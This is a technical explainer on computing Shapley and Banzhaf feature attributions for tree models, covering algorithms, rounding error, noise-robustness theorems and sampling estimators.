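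Their v follows both branches at a split on a missing feature and weights each by its share of the training points. It needs only the tree and these shares, and it equals the marginal expectation if the features are independent. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes this as the most widely used version of SHAP for trees, although it can give different explanations for two trees that always make the same predictions.

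Suppose a tree with two splits was trained on 100 loan applicants. The first split separates 60 applicants with high incomes, whose predicted risk of default is 0.1, from 40 with low incomes. The second divides those 40 by length of employment. The 10 with short employment have a predicted risk of 0.9, and the other 30 have 0.3. We want to explain the prediction of 0.9 for an applicant with a low income and short employment.

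With no features known, v is 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.24. It is 0.45 with income alone, 0.42 with employment alone and 0.90 with both. Income adds 0.21 to the empty coalition and 0.48 to employment, an average of 0.345. Employment adds 0.18 to the empty coalition and 0.45 to income, an average of 0.315. With only two features, the Shapley and Banzhaf values both equal these averages.

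This direct method has to go through every coalition, which is impossible for a large tree. The fast algorithms handle one leaf at a time instead. Each leaf starts with its contribution to v(∅), which is its prediction times its share of the training points. Adding a feature to the coalition multiplies this contribution by 0 if the applicant fails any of the leaf's conditions on that feature. Otherwise, it multiplies the contribution by 1 divided by the share of training points that took the leaf's branch at the splits on that feature.

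| Leaf | Contribution to v(∅) | Factor for income | Factor for employment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low income, short employment | 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 1/0.40 = 2.5 | 1/0.25 = 4 |
| Low income, long employment | 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 2.5 | 0 |
| High income | 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0 | 1 (no split on employment) |

With both features known, the first leaf contributes 0.09 × 2.5 × 4 = 0.90 and the other two contribute nothing. In general,

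$$v(S)=\sum_{\text{leaves }l}R_l\prod_{i\in S}q_{l,i}$$

where $R_l$ is leaf l's contribution to v(∅) and $q_{l,i}$ is its factor for feature i. A feature that does not appear on the path to the leaf has a factor of 1 and can be ignored there.

### One product or a list of sums

Adding feature i to S changes leaf l's term by $R_l\,(q_{l,i}-1)$ times the product of the factors already in S. An algorithm therefore needs the average of that product over all coalitions of the other features. For the Banzhaf value, each of the other features joins independently with probability 1/2, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

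$$\phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}}=\sum_{l}R_l\,(q_{l,i}-1)\prod_{j\ne i}\frac{1+q_{l,j}}{2}$$

For income, the three leaves give 0.09 × 1.5 × 2.5 = 0.3375, 0.09 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.0675 and 0.06 × (−1) = −0.06. The total is 0.345, as before.

The Shapley value does not split into a product like this, because a coalition's weight depends on its size. The difference appears once a path contains a third feature. Suppose a split on age divides the first leaf in half, and the applicant falls in one half. That half has a factor of 4 for employment and 2 for age. The products over coalitions without income are 1 for the empty coalition, 4 for employment alone, 2 for age alone, and 8 for both.

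The Banzhaf average is (1 + 4 + 2 + 8)/4 = 3.75, which is also 2.5 × 1.5. The Shapley value gives each coalition size a weight of one third, so its average is (1 + 3 + 8)/3 = 4. To compute it, the algorithm must keep a separate sum for each size, here 1, 6 and 8. Adding a fourth feature with a factor of 3 to the path changes these sums to 1, 9, 26 and 24, because each old coalition can either include the new feature or leave it out. For the Banzhaf value, the algorithm only multiplies 3.75 by (1 + 3)/2 to get 7.5.

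On a path with D features, each such update takes about D steps for the Shapley value and one step for the Banzhaf value.

### Two separate savings

TreeSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues introduced for Shapley values, walks down the tree and updates the list of sums at every node. With L leaves and a maximum depth of D, this takes on the order of LD steps. At each leaf, it then removes each of the up to D features from the list to find the sums without that feature. Each removal takes D steps, so the removals take LD² steps and account for most of the total. An ensemble of T trees takes on the order of TLD² + n steps, where n is the number of results to set up.

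Karczmarz and colleagues noticed that many of these removals repeat the same work. In the tree with two splits, both leaves under the low-income branch have the same factor for income, so an algorithm can add their contributions first and remove income once for the pair. In general, this takes about one removal per node, instead of one for every feature on the path to every leaf.

| Steps for T trees | Shapley | Banzhaf |
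| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate removals at each leaf | TLD² + n | TLD + n |
| Grouped removals | TLD + n | TL + n |

The last entry is the best possible order, because just reading the trees takes TL steps and writing out the results takes n.

*Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value* (Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of the work, compares running times of TL + n for Banzhaf values and TLD² + n for Shapley values. Only one of the two factors of D comes from using the Banzhaf value. The other comes from grouping, which speeds up the computation of both values.

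The saving also depends on v. Another version of TreeSHAP fills in missing features from R rows of background data and takes TRL + n steps. Karczmarz and colleagues say the same algorithm can compute Banzhaf values within the same bound, so Banzhaf values are not asymptotically faster in this case.

### Measured times

The researchers timed their algorithms on the four datasets they had used to compare rankings, using one processor thread. They also timed two implementations of TreeSHAP, one from the SHAP package and one of their own. The table gives the faster TreeSHAP time for each model.

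| Model | Maximum depth | Banzhaf | Shapley, grouped removals | TreeSHAP | Fastest Shapley time ÷ Banzhaf time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health insurance, boosted | 4 | 24 s | 52 s | 35 s | 1.5 |
| NHANES, boosted | 4 | 50 s | 2 min 28 s | 1 min 28 s | 1.8 |
| Boston, boosted | 6 | 0.48 s | 0.56 s | 0.63 s | 1.2 |
| Flights, boosted | 10 | 13 min 18 s | 1 h 47 min | 48 min 8 s | 3.6 |
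| Boston, single tree | 10 | 0.41 s | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 1.0 |
| NHANES, single tree | 40 | 3.6 s | 35 s | 43 s | 9.8 |
| Health insurance, single tree | 60 | 4 min 55 s | 23 min 18 s | 30 min 55 s | 4.7 |
| Flights, single tree | 100 | 14 min 28 s | 5 h 23 min | 5 h 9 min | 21 |

On boosted ensembles, the tree models that analysts explain most often, computing Banzhaf values was 1.2 to 3.6 times as fast as the best Shapley implementation. Speedups of around ten times or more occurred only on two deep single trees. There was no difference on the single Boston tree, although Karczmarz and colleagues describe the Banzhaf algorithm as substantially faster on every model.

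Depth alone does not predict the saving. The health insurance tree is deeper than the NHANES tree, but its saving is only half as large, probably because its dataset has only 14 columns. A path of 60 splits has to reuse features, and the list of sums needs at most one more entry than the number of distinct features on the path.

Grouping helped Shapley values surprisingly little. The improved algorithm beat the faster TreeSHAP implementation on only three of the eight models. One likely reason is that it pads every list to the same length with dummy features, so short paths take as much computation as long ones. Real trees are usually unbalanced and have many short paths. On sufficiently deep artificial trees with paths of equal length, the improved algorithms for both values were orders of magnitude faster than the older ones.

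### Rounding errors

Computers round the result of each operation, to about 16 significant digits in the usual double format. The Banzhaf calculation consists mostly of multiplications and divisions, each of which adds only a tiny relative error. Removing a feature with factor q means dividing by (1 + q)/2, which is never less than 1/2. Sankowski, one of the paper's authors, gives a bound of $(1+\epsilon)^{O(D)}-1$ on the relative error in the talk *Can algorithmics be useful in machine learning?*, where ε is the rounding error of one operation. For a depth of D = 100 in double precision, this is on the order of $10^{-14}$. Positive and negative contributions from different leaves can still cancel in the final sum, but this can happen with Shapley values too.

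Removing a feature from the Shapley list requires subtraction. For example, to remove employment, which has a factor of 4, from the list 1, 6, 8, we keep the 1 and compute 6 − 4 × 1 = 2. The new list is 1, 2, which contains the sums for age alone. In a longer list, each new entry is the old entry minus 4 times the new entry before it, so an error in the first entry is multiplied by 4 in the second, by 16 in the third, and so on. The algorithms also include the size weights in these entries, which changes the multipliers, but errors can still build up this way.

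Karczmarz and colleagues measured the error in computed Shapley and Banzhaf values on an artificial tree. The leaves on one side of the root all predict 0, and those on the other side all predict 777. Every node below the root has one child that is a leaf and one that continues downwards, so the tree is deep but has few leaves. Only the feature at the root affects the prediction, so all other features should get exactly zero. The error in the Shapley values grew exponentially with depth and reached about 1 at a depth of around 50, where it dominated the results. The error in the Banzhaf values stayed negligible.

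Shapley implementations can also disagree at ordinary tree depths. On the boosted NHANES model, whose trees have a depth of at most four, two double-precision implementations ranked the top ten features differently for some predictions. The researchers suspect rounding, but an error that grows exponentially with depth should still be small after only four features. Some other difference between the implementations seems at least as likely.

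Shapley values must add up to the prediction, a property called efficiency, so a wrong total means there is an error. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) ran this check on an XGBoost model that detects network intrusions from 39 features. Over 50 predictions, the sum of the attributions was off by at most $4.3\times10^{-6}$ on the log-odds scale, far too little to affect an explanation. A correct total does not prove that every attribution is right, since errors can offset each other. Banzhaf values need not add up to the prediction, so they have no such simple check.

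Sankowski's talk also mentions a version of TreeSHAP that avoids subtraction. It is too slow for practical use, but in experiments its rounding errors were similar to those of the Banzhaf algorithm. The large errors therefore come from how TreeSHAP computes Shapley values, and a better algorithm can avoid them.

Unlike evaluation noise, rounding error arises while the algorithm combines correct values of v, and higher precision reduces it. A fixed tree has no evaluation noise, so these experiments cannot show whether Banzhaf or Shapley values are more robust to it.

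### Faster but less stable

*Linear TreeShap* (2022) also reduced the order for Shapley values to TLD. In the paper's own tests on trees of depth 2 to 18, it was faster than TreeSHAP and Fast TreeSHAP at every depth. The second version of Fast TreeSHAP used so much memory that it had to fall back on the first version at depth 18 on one of the two datasets.

This speedup made the results less accurate. Linear TreeShap treats the list of sums as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores the polynomial's values at D points instead. Recovering the coefficients requires inverting a matrix, which can turn small errors in the values into large errors in the coefficients. Li and colleagues show that the condition number, which limits how much the errors can grow, already exceeds 100,000 at a depth of 20. The improved Shapley algorithm of Karczmarz and colleagues has the same weakness, because its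 removal step amounts to solving a similarly sensitive equation. Li and colleagues add that the published code for Linear TreeShap reduces the problem by using fewer points where possible, but this raises the number of steps for one tree from the order of LD to D³ + LD.

### Shapley values as an average of Banzhaf values

The solution came from describing semivalues by a probability t, which is always 1/2 for the Banzhaf value and uniform between 0 and 1 for the Shapley value. For a fixed t, the calculation for a leaf is again a single product, with (1 − t) + tq in place of (1 + q)/2. The resulting values are called weighted Banzhaf values. An algorithm can compute them for several values of t and average them to get the Shapley value, without keeping a list of sums.

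In the example with income, employment and age, the product for a given t is (1 + 3t)(1 + t). Its value at t = 1/2 is the Banzhaf average, 3.75, and its mean over all t from 0 to 1 is the Shapley average, 4. Two well-chosen points are enough to find this mean. The product is about 1.979 at t = 0.2113 and about 6.021 at t = 0.7887, which average to 4. This method of choosing points and weights is called Gauss–Legendre quadrature. With k points it is exact for polynomials up to degree 2k − 1, so about d/2 points are enough for a path with d distinct features.

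Li and colleagues use this in TreeGrad-Shap. Each point requires on the order of L steps, the same as one run of the Banzhaf algorithm, so the total for one tree is of order LD. All the factors in the products are nonnegative, and the algorithm doesn't need subtraction to remove a feature. In their tests, the error of Linear TreeShap was up to $10^{15}$ times as large as that of TreeGrad-Shap.

*QuadraSHAP* (2026), which also uses quadrature, compared several algorithms on trees of depth 100 by how far the Shapley values were from adding up correctly:

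| Algorithm | Error in the total at depth 100 |
| --- | --- |
| SHAP and Fast TreeSHAP | about $10^{9}$ |
| SHAP-IQ | about $10^{30}$ |
| Linear TreeShap | $10^{186}$ to $10^{271}$ |
| QuadraSHAP | at most $10^{-13}$ |

It was also the fastest of these on all five datasets, 2 to 4 times as fast as Linear TreeShap and 15 to 30 times as fast as SHAP and Fast TreeSHAP. These results make it more plausible that rounding distorted the Shapley values Karczmarz and colleagues computed for their deepest trees. They also show that Shapley values can be computed accurately at that depth.

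### How much of the speed gap remains?

Wettenstein and colleagues removed most of the remaining dependence on depth by always using eight points. This is exact for paths with up to 16 distinct features, and on longer paths the error is smaller than single-precision rounding error. In their hardest test, on an ensemble with up to 48 distinct features on a path, using more than eight points gave no practical improvement, while TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32.

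On 12 XGBoost ensembles, the method computed Shapley values 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. On a graphics processor (GPU), it was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as the existing GPU version. XGBoost has adopted the processor version to replace TreeSHAP. The SHAP package uses XGBoost's code for XGBoost models, so many analysts will get the faster Shapley values without changing anything.

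The Banzhaf value still needs only one point where the Shapley value needs eight, so in principle it is still faster to compute. In practice the difference should be much smaller than a factor of eight, because modern processors can handle several points at once. The new code processes four at a time on an ordinary processor and 32 on a GPU. In a separate comparison in Python, TreeGrad-Shap took 2.5 times as long as the eight-point method on a model where it used 3 points, and 2.3 times as long on one where it used 26, so the number of points evidently had little effect on the running time there. Wettenstein and colleagues did not time Banzhaf values, so it is unknown how much faster they are.

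*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) presents Woodelf, an algorithm that translates trees into logical formulas and can compute Shapley values, Banzhaf values or feature interactions with the same code. It works with either rule for missing features. On two large industrial datasets, it was 16 to 31 times as fast on a CPU, and 24 to 333 times as fast on a GPU, as the best earlier method for explanations with background data. Its preparation time grows exponentially with tree depth, so it is impractical for very deep trees. The follow-up *WOODELF-HD* (2026) addresses that case.

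For a boosted ensemble of shallow trees, neither speed nor rounding error is now a strong reason to choose Banzhaf over Shapley values. Speed could still matter in software that only offers the original TreeSHAP, or when an analyst explains millions of predictions and even a small speedup saves hours. For very deep trees, the choice of algorithm matters more than the choice between Banzhaf and Shapley values, since a stable Shapley algorithm avoids the errors that made Banzhaf values look so much more accurate in 2021.

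## Why are Banzhaf values provably the least sensitive to noise?

A numerically stable algorithm prevents rounding errors, but it cannot correct noise in v itself. Wang and Jia prove a limit on how much of this noise a semivalue can tolerate before two clearly different players swap ranks, and the limit is higher for Banzhaf values than for other semivalues. With 20 players, it is about 39 times as high as for Shapley values. This is the strongest theoretical argument for Banzhaf values, but how much it matters depends on how one measures noise and which pairs of players one compares.

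### The safety margin

Wang and Jia treat v as a list of $2^n$ numbers, one for each coalition. Noise turns this list into another one, $\hat v$, and the size of the disturbance is the Euclidean distance between the two:

$$\|\hat v-v\|=\sqrt{\sum_{S\subseteq N}\big(\hat v(S)-v(S)\big)^2}$$

If noise changes one value by 0.03 and another by 0.04, the total disturbance is 0.05.

When two features are almost equal, a tiny disturbance can swap their order under any semivalue, so such pairs are of little use for measuring robustness. The definition therefore covers only pairs with a clear leader. Feature i is τ-distinguishable from feature j if $\Delta_s$, its average lead over j at coalition size s, is at least τ at every size. The safety margin is the smallest disturbance, across all v that meet this condition, that can make the pair tie or swap places.

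To find it, write the gap between the two features as

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}q_S\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\big],\qquad q_S=p_{|S|}+p_{|S|+1}$$

The weights $q_S$ add up to 1 for every semivalue. If i leads by exactly τ at every size, the gap is therefore τ under all of them. An adversary who wants to close this gap with the smallest total disturbance should lower each $v(S\cup\{i\})$ and raise each $v(S\cup\{j\})$ in proportion to $q_S$. The disturbance is then

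$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\sum_S q_S^2}}$$

Semivalues differ here only in the sum of their squared weights. When $2^{n-2}$ weights must add up to 1, this sum is smallest if they are all equal, as they are for the Banzhaf value. Any other weighting gives the adversary some heavily weighted coalitions to attack.

The 2 under the root is there because the adversary changes values for both i and j. Wang and Jia's proof omits it, which makes their published margins too large by a factor of √2. A game with two players shows the error. If v({i}) = τ and v({j}) = 0, moving each by τ/2 produces a tie, with a total disturbance of about 0.71τ, but the published formula gives τ. The factor is the same for every semivalue, so the comparison between them still holds. These are the published margins:

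| | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | $\tau$ | $\tau\,(n-1)\Big/\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{s}^{-1}}$ | $2^{n/2-1}\,\tau$ |
| n = 4 | 1τ | 1.90τ | 2τ |
| n = 10 | 1τ | 5.8τ | 16τ |
| n = 20 | 1τ | 13τ | 512τ |
| n = 100 | 1τ | 70τ | about $6\times10^{14}$τ |

With four features, the Banzhaf margin is only about 5% larger than the Shapley margin. After that, the Banzhaf margin doubles with every two additional features, while the Shapley margin grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

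Other semivalues share the Banzhaf value's margin, which is the largest possible. Wang and Jia point out that the weights $p_s$ may also alternate between two numbers, one for even sizes and one for odd sizes, since the margin depends only on the sum of neighbouring weights. They see no natural reason to treat odd and even sizes differently. Doing so would not change the ranking, because equal $q_S$ give equal gaps between features.

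### Four coalitions out of a million

With 20 features, there are about a million coalitions, and more than half a million of them contain exactly one of i and j. To make i and j tie under the Banzhaf value with the smallest possible perturbation, an adversary has to change the value of each of these coalitions by τ/2.

Under the Shapley value, changing the values of four coalitions is enough to close the gap between i and j: {i}, {j}, the coalition of all features except i, and the coalition of all features except j. Each value has to move by 4.75τ, or 0.475 if τ is 0.1. Under the Banzhaf value, the same four values would have to move by about 65,500τ. Leave-one-out is even more sensitive to noise than the Shapley value, because its ranking of i and j depends on only two coalitions.

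This concentration of weight also makes Shapley values easier to protect from noise. If an analyst repeats the evaluations of the 40 coalitions of size 1 or 19 until their noise is negligible, the Shapley margin against noise in the remaining coalitions is about 53τ instead of 13τ, in the table's units. Doing the same for sizes 2 and 18, for 420 coalitions in total, raises it to about 147τ. These figures follow from the formula above and are not published results. The Banzhaf margin is still larger, but by far less than in the original comparison.

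### How much the attributions change

The safety margin concerns only the order of the features. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) studies how much the attributions themselves can change. It measures the change in the list of n attributions by Euclidean distance and calculates the largest possible ratio of this change to the disturbance in v.

| Largest amplification | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
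| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | $\sqrt{n+1}$ | $\sqrt{2/n}$ | $2^{1-n/2}$ |
| n = 4 | 2.24 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| n = 20 | 4.58 | 0.32 | 0.002 |

Wang and Jia also prove that the Banzhaf value has the smallest amplification of all semivalues. Leave-one-out has the largest. However, the Shapley value has the smallest amplification among values that satisfy efficiency. Lin and colleagues prove this for a class that includes values that treat features differently according to their order.

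To see why, suppose noise in the four-feature game raises the full coalition's value by 0.05 and lowers the empty coalition's by 0.05. Attributions that satisfy efficiency must then add up to 0.1 more than before. Shapley values do this with the smallest possible Euclidean change, an equal increase of 0.025 in each attribution. Each Banzhaf value rises by only 0.0125, because Banzhaf values do not have to satisfy efficiency.

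The choice between the two therefore depends partly on whether the attributions have to add up. An insurer who itemises a premium needs them to, and so cannot get a smaller worst-case amplification than Shapley values give. Efficiency also limits the amplification to at most 2 for the values that Lin and colleagues consider, however many features there are, whereas the amplification of leave-one-out grows without limit.

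A large change in the attributions does not necessarily change their ranking. The disturbance in the example causes the largest possible change in the Shapley values, but it raises them all equally, so their order stays the same.

Absolute changes are also hard to compare because semivalues can have different scales when they do not satisfy efficiency. The same change can be small for one semivalue and large for another, which Wang and Jia give as their reason for focusing on rankings. For example, if ten features have an effect of 1 only jointly, each has a Shapley value of 0.1 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.002. An error of 0.002 is then small relative to the Shapley value but about as large as the Banzhaf value.

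### Total disturbance and error per evaluation

The exponential advantage of Banzhaf values comes from measuring the disturbance as a Euclidean norm over all $2^n$ coalitions. If every v(S) is off by ε, this norm is $2^{n/2}\varepsilon$, which grows as fast as the Banzhaf margin. With 20 features, an error of 0.01 in every value gives a total disturbance of more than 10. The margin for 20 features is 512τ, but errors of τ/2 in individual evaluations are enough to produce a tie if they fall in the worst pattern. This limit of τ/2 is the same for any number of features.

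Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf all have the same safety margin, τ/2, if we limit the error of each evaluation instead of the total error. Suppose no v(S) is off by more than ε. The weights $q_S$ add up to 1, so the gap between i and j can change by at most 2ε under any semivalue, and an adversary can always reach this limit.

Lin and colleagues find a similar tie for the size of the attributions. If each evaluation is off by at most ε, their bound on the change is $2\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$ for all three values, but only leave-one-out can reach it for every n. For Banzhaf values, the total disturbance is at most $2^{n/2}\varepsilon$, and multiplying it by the amplification of $2^{1-n/2}$ gives a bound of 2ε. Shapley values can be described as an average over a probability t with which features join. For a given t, the bound is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{t(1-t)}$, and averaging this from t = 0 to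 t = 1 gives πε. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the advantage of Banzhaf over Shapley values is at most a factor of 1.6, regardless of n.

Limiting the noise in each evaluation suits some practical questions better than limiting the total noise, such as whether an explanation changes much when the input changes slightly. Lin and colleagues show that with either the baseline rule or the marginal expectation, no v(S) changes by more than L times the change in the input, where L is the most the model's output can change per unit of change in the input. The guarantee is weaker for the conditional expectation, because changing the known features also changes the distribution of the missing ones.

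The conditional expectation is better at giving similar models similar explanations. Its guarantee depends only on how far the models differ on realistic inputs, whereas the other two rules can also reveal differences on artificial ones. In all these cases, the guarantee is the same for Shapley and Banzhaf values, so the choice between them matters less than the model and the rule for missing features. In experiments with wine-quality data and handwritten digits, training networks with weight decay, which keeps their weights small, made Shapley values less sensitive to changes in the input.

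### Is a worst case the right test?

Wang and Jia defend a worst-case definition of robustness, even though noise from random training or sampling is not adversarial, partly because the actual distribution of noise is so hard to work out. In their example, a one-parameter linear regression is trained by gradient descent on the full dataset from a random starting value. Even there, the validation error follows a generalised chi-squared distribution, whose probabilities have no convenient formula. A definition tailored to the noise would also require its distribution for each of the $2^n$ coalitions.

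They also argue that people often do not know the source of the noise in advance. It could come from hardware faults, software bugs or a deliberate attack, and a worst-case guarantee covers all of these. They compare this with research on adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker alters to mislead a model), where worst-case definitions are common. But they acknowledge that the worst-case assumption may be too strong when the source is known.

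Analysts who explain a fixed model often do know the source. If v(S) is an average over randomly drawn replacement values, for example, they can estimate its error from the draws. The worst case is not essential to the advantage of Banzhaf values, though. Suppose the errors in all the evaluations are independent and have the same standard deviation σ. The error in the gap between two features then has a standard deviation of

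$$\sigma\sqrt{2\sum_S q_S^2}$$

The same square root determines the safety margin. With 20 features, this error is about 0.11σ for Shapley values and 0.003σ for Banzhaf values. The Banzhaf value gives substantial weight to many more coalitions, so more of the errors cancel.

Equal noise in every coalition is still a strong assumption. When the noise comes from replacement values, the full coalition has none because no feature is missing, and coalitions that lack only one feature often have little. Shapley values weight these coalitions heavily, so the formula can overstate how sensitive Shapley values are to noise. Shared errors are another exception, since they do not cancel the way independent errors do.

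The theorem assumes exact attributions calculated from all coalitions, so it does not cover sampling error. It also does not explain the rounding errors that Karczmarz and colleagues found with correct values of v, although Wang and Jia cite those results as confirmation.

### Pairs without a clear leader

The theorem applies only when i leads j by at least τ at every coalition size, which excludes many pairs. These include all the pairs that Shapley and Banzhaf values order differently when there is no noise, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

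No pair of features in the four-feature game meets the condition. A leads B at size 0 but trails it at sizes 1 and 2, and C leads B at size 0 but trails it at size 1. C leads A at size 1 and ties with it at sizes 0 and 2. C and D are interchangeable.

For a particular v, the smallest disturbance that produces a tie is the actual gap divided by $\sqrt{2\sum_S q_S^2}$. With four features, this square root is about 0.745 for Shapley and 0.707 for Banzhaf, so differences in the gap can easily outweigh it:

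| Pair | Shapley gap | Disturbance for a tie, Shapley | Banzhaf gap | Disturbance for a tie, Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C and A | 0.04 | 0.054 | 0.06 | 0.085 |
| C and B | 0.08 | 0.107 | 0.03 | 0.042 |
| A and B | 0.04 (A ahead) | 0.054 | 0.03 (B ahead) | 0.042 |

The Banzhaf value is more robust for C and A, but less robust for the other two pairs. If the analyst wants the top two features, C and D, the critical competitor is A under Shapley and B under Banzhaf. A disturbance of 0.054 is enough to bring A level with C under Shapley, and 0.042 is enough to bring B level under Banzhaf, so the Shapley top two are slightly more secure by this measure.

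Interactions among many features can make the difference much larger. In a model with 11 features, suppose ten have a combined effect of 1 only when all ten are present, and the last is irrelevant. The gap between a relevant feature and the irrelevant one is 0.1 under Shapley and 1/512 under Banzhaf. Making the two tie takes a total disturbance of 0.46 under Shapley but only 0.03 under Banzhaf, where changing 1,024 values by less than 0.001 each is enough.

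The number of features also matters. With nine more irrelevant features in the same model, for a total of 20, the required disturbances are 0.92 for Shapley and 0.71 for Banzhaf. The gaps are the same as before, but the Banzhaf value now spreads its weight over many more coalitions. With 30 features, the Banzhaf value is clearly more robust, even though its gap is still about 51 times smaller than the Shapley gap. Having many features therefore favours Banzhaf values on some pairs the theorem doesn't cover, but it does not guarantee an advantage on every pair.

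### Cutting off small values of v

Chhablani and colleagues try to reduce noise further by cutting off small values of v. For their players, the edges of a graph, v(S) is the drop in the predicted probability of a class after the deletion of the edges in S. They replace v(S) with

$$v'(S)=\max(v(S)-B,\,0)$$

where B is a small threshold. If B is 0.05, a value of 0.02 becomes 0 and a value of 0.30 becomes 0.25. Unlike a rule that turns every value into 0 or 1, this function has no sudden jump at the threshold.

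They claim that the threshold leaves the safety margin of every semivalue unchanged. The first step of their proof correctly states that the threshold never increases the difference between a correct value and a noisy one. With B = 0.05, for example, 0.02 and 0.04 both become 0, while 0.30 and 0.33 remain 0.03 apart. The threshold therefore never increases the total disturbance.

The proof then applies Wang and Jia's formula for the margin to v′ with the same τ. This requires that i still lead j by at least τ at every size after the cut-off. The proof does not establish this, and the cut-off can shrink the differences between players as well as the noise.

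Suppose there are only two players, with v({i}) = 0.3 and v({j}) = 0.1, and B is 0.2. The cut-off turns these values into 0.1 and 0, which halves the gap. Lowering v({i}) by 0.1 is then enough to cause a tie, whereas without the cut-off a tie takes a total disturbance of about 0.14. If both original values are below 0.2, the players tie without any noise, so the margin is zero. In larger games, the cut-off can even reverse the order without noise, if i leads mainly in coalitions whose values are set to zero and j leads in some that remain.

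The theorem is therefore false if τ refers to the lead before the cut-off. The proof supports the narrower claim that the original margin still applies if i leads j by τ at every size after the cut-off. Banzhaf values then keep their advantage over Shapley values for that pair. A cut-off can help when values below B are mostly noise, but it can also remove the information that separates two players.

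## Does the robustness hold with real noise and few samples?

The safety margin applies to exact values, which require all $2^n$ evaluations. Wang and Jia considered a similar margin for values estimated from a sample, but concluded that it could not be used to compare the values alone, because it would also depend on the estimator. An analyst has to choose both a value and an estimator, and together they determine how much noise affects the attributions.

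### How much noise is left after m evaluations?

Suppose every evaluation returns v(S) plus an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The following calculation, which is not from a published source, gives the noise left in one attribution after m evaluations.

Simple Monte Carlo uses two evaluations for each marginal contribution, so m evaluations give each of the n features m/(2n) marginal contributions. Each marginal contribution is the difference between two noisy numbers, so its noise variance is 2σ², and averaging reduces this to 4nσ²/m. Permutation sampling gets twice as many marginal contributions from the same number of evaluations, so its noise variance is 2nσ²/m.

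MSR subtracts the mean of about half the evaluations from the mean of the other half. Each mean has a noise variance of 2σ²/m, so the difference has a noise variance of 4σ²/m, regardless of n. Kernel Banzhaf, which uses regression, has nearly the same noise variance. The noise variances of its coefficients are σ² times the diagonal of $(\tilde A^\top\tilde A)^{-1}$, where $\tilde A$ contains the sampled rows. As in the full regression, the products of different columns nearly vanish, so this inverse is close to 4/m times the identity matrix. With 20 features and 400 evaluations, the remaining products add about 5% to the noise variance.

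For Shapley values, the weighted reuse estimator has a noise variance of about 2Hσ²/m, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). This formula leaves out an error that is the same for every feature and so cannot change their order. For leave-one-out, the table assumes the analyst evaluates each of its n + 1 coalitions equally often.

| Value and estimator | Standard deviation of the noise | n = 20, m = 400 | n = 2,000, m = 50,000 |
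| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banzhaf, MSR or Kernel Banzhaf | $2\sigma/\sqrt m$ | 0.10σ | 0.009σ |
| Shapley, weighted reuse | $\sigma\sqrt{2H/m}$ | 0.13σ | 0.018σ |
| Shapley, permutation sampling | $\sigma\sqrt{2n/m}$ | 0.32σ | 0.28σ |
| Leave-one-out | $\sigma\sqrt{2(n+1)/m}$ | 0.32σ | 0.28σ |
| Banzhaf, simple Monte Carlo | $2\sigma\sqrt{n/m}$ | 0.45σ | 0.40σ |

At a fixed budget, the choice of estimator matters more than the exponential safety margin of Banzhaf values. With 20 features, that margin is about 39 times the Shapley margin, yet after 400 evaluations, Banzhaf values from simple Monte Carlo are noisier than Shapley values from permutation sampling. Switching the Banzhaf estimator to MSR reduces the noise by a factor of 4.5, while switching from Shapley to Banzhaf values, with a reuse estimator for both, reduces it by a factor of only 1.3.

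The exponential advantage came from evaluating every coalition once. For 20 features, the noise in the gap between two exact Banzhaf values is 0.003σ because it averages over a million evaluations. With 400 evaluations, the noise in the MSR estimate of the same gap is 0.14σ, about 50 times as much.

The exact calculation evaluates each of the few heavily weighted Shapley coalitions only once, but a sampler can evaluate them repeatedly and average out their errors. If the analyst wants the value of only one feature, every semivalue can reach an error of 2σ/√m with m evaluations. The weights of the coalitions with that feature add up to 1, and so do the weights of those without it. Distributing the evaluations in proportion to the weights therefore gives the difference between two averages of m/2 evaluations each. Leave-one-out does this by evaluating two coalitions m/2 times each.

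This averaging works only if each repeat has a new error. If an analyst fixes the random seed for each coalition, a repeat returns the same error. The noise for weighted reuse at n = 20 and m = 400 then rises from 0.13σ to about 0.15σ, still far below the noise for permutation sampling.

Wang and Jia also prove a worst-case guarantee for MSR with noisy evaluations. If every v(S) is off by σ, the guarantee allows an extra error of 2σ, which they describe as small but which more evaluations don't reduce. This bound is far too pessimistic for independent noise, which adds an error of only 0.1σ after 400 evaluations, but it is accurate for systematic errors. If every coalition with feature i comes out too high by σ and every other coalition too low by σ, the value of i rises by 2σ under every semivalue.

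### Noise from random training

Wang and Jia's experiments concern data valuation, so the players are training examples and the noise comes from randomness in training. For the main experiment, they took 2,000 images from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, and mislabeled a tenth of them. They sampled 50,000 subsets for each value and trained five networks on each subset with different random seeds, which produced five versions of every image's value.

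They then compared the five versions for 20 images, five of them mislabelled. The average rank correlation between versions was about 0.856 for Banzhaf values, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out. A correlation of 1 means the same order every time, and 0 means unrelated orders, so the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings depended almost entirely on randomness in training. With both of those methods, the estimates for the five mislabelled images overlapped heavily with those for the correctly labelled ones.

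Results were similar on the wider dataset, where Banzhaf values were much more consistent than Shapley or leave-one-out values. For any k up to 50, fewer than 10% of the images in the top or bottom k% under Shapley or leave-one-out stayed there in all five versions. Random rankings would give about 6% at k = 50.

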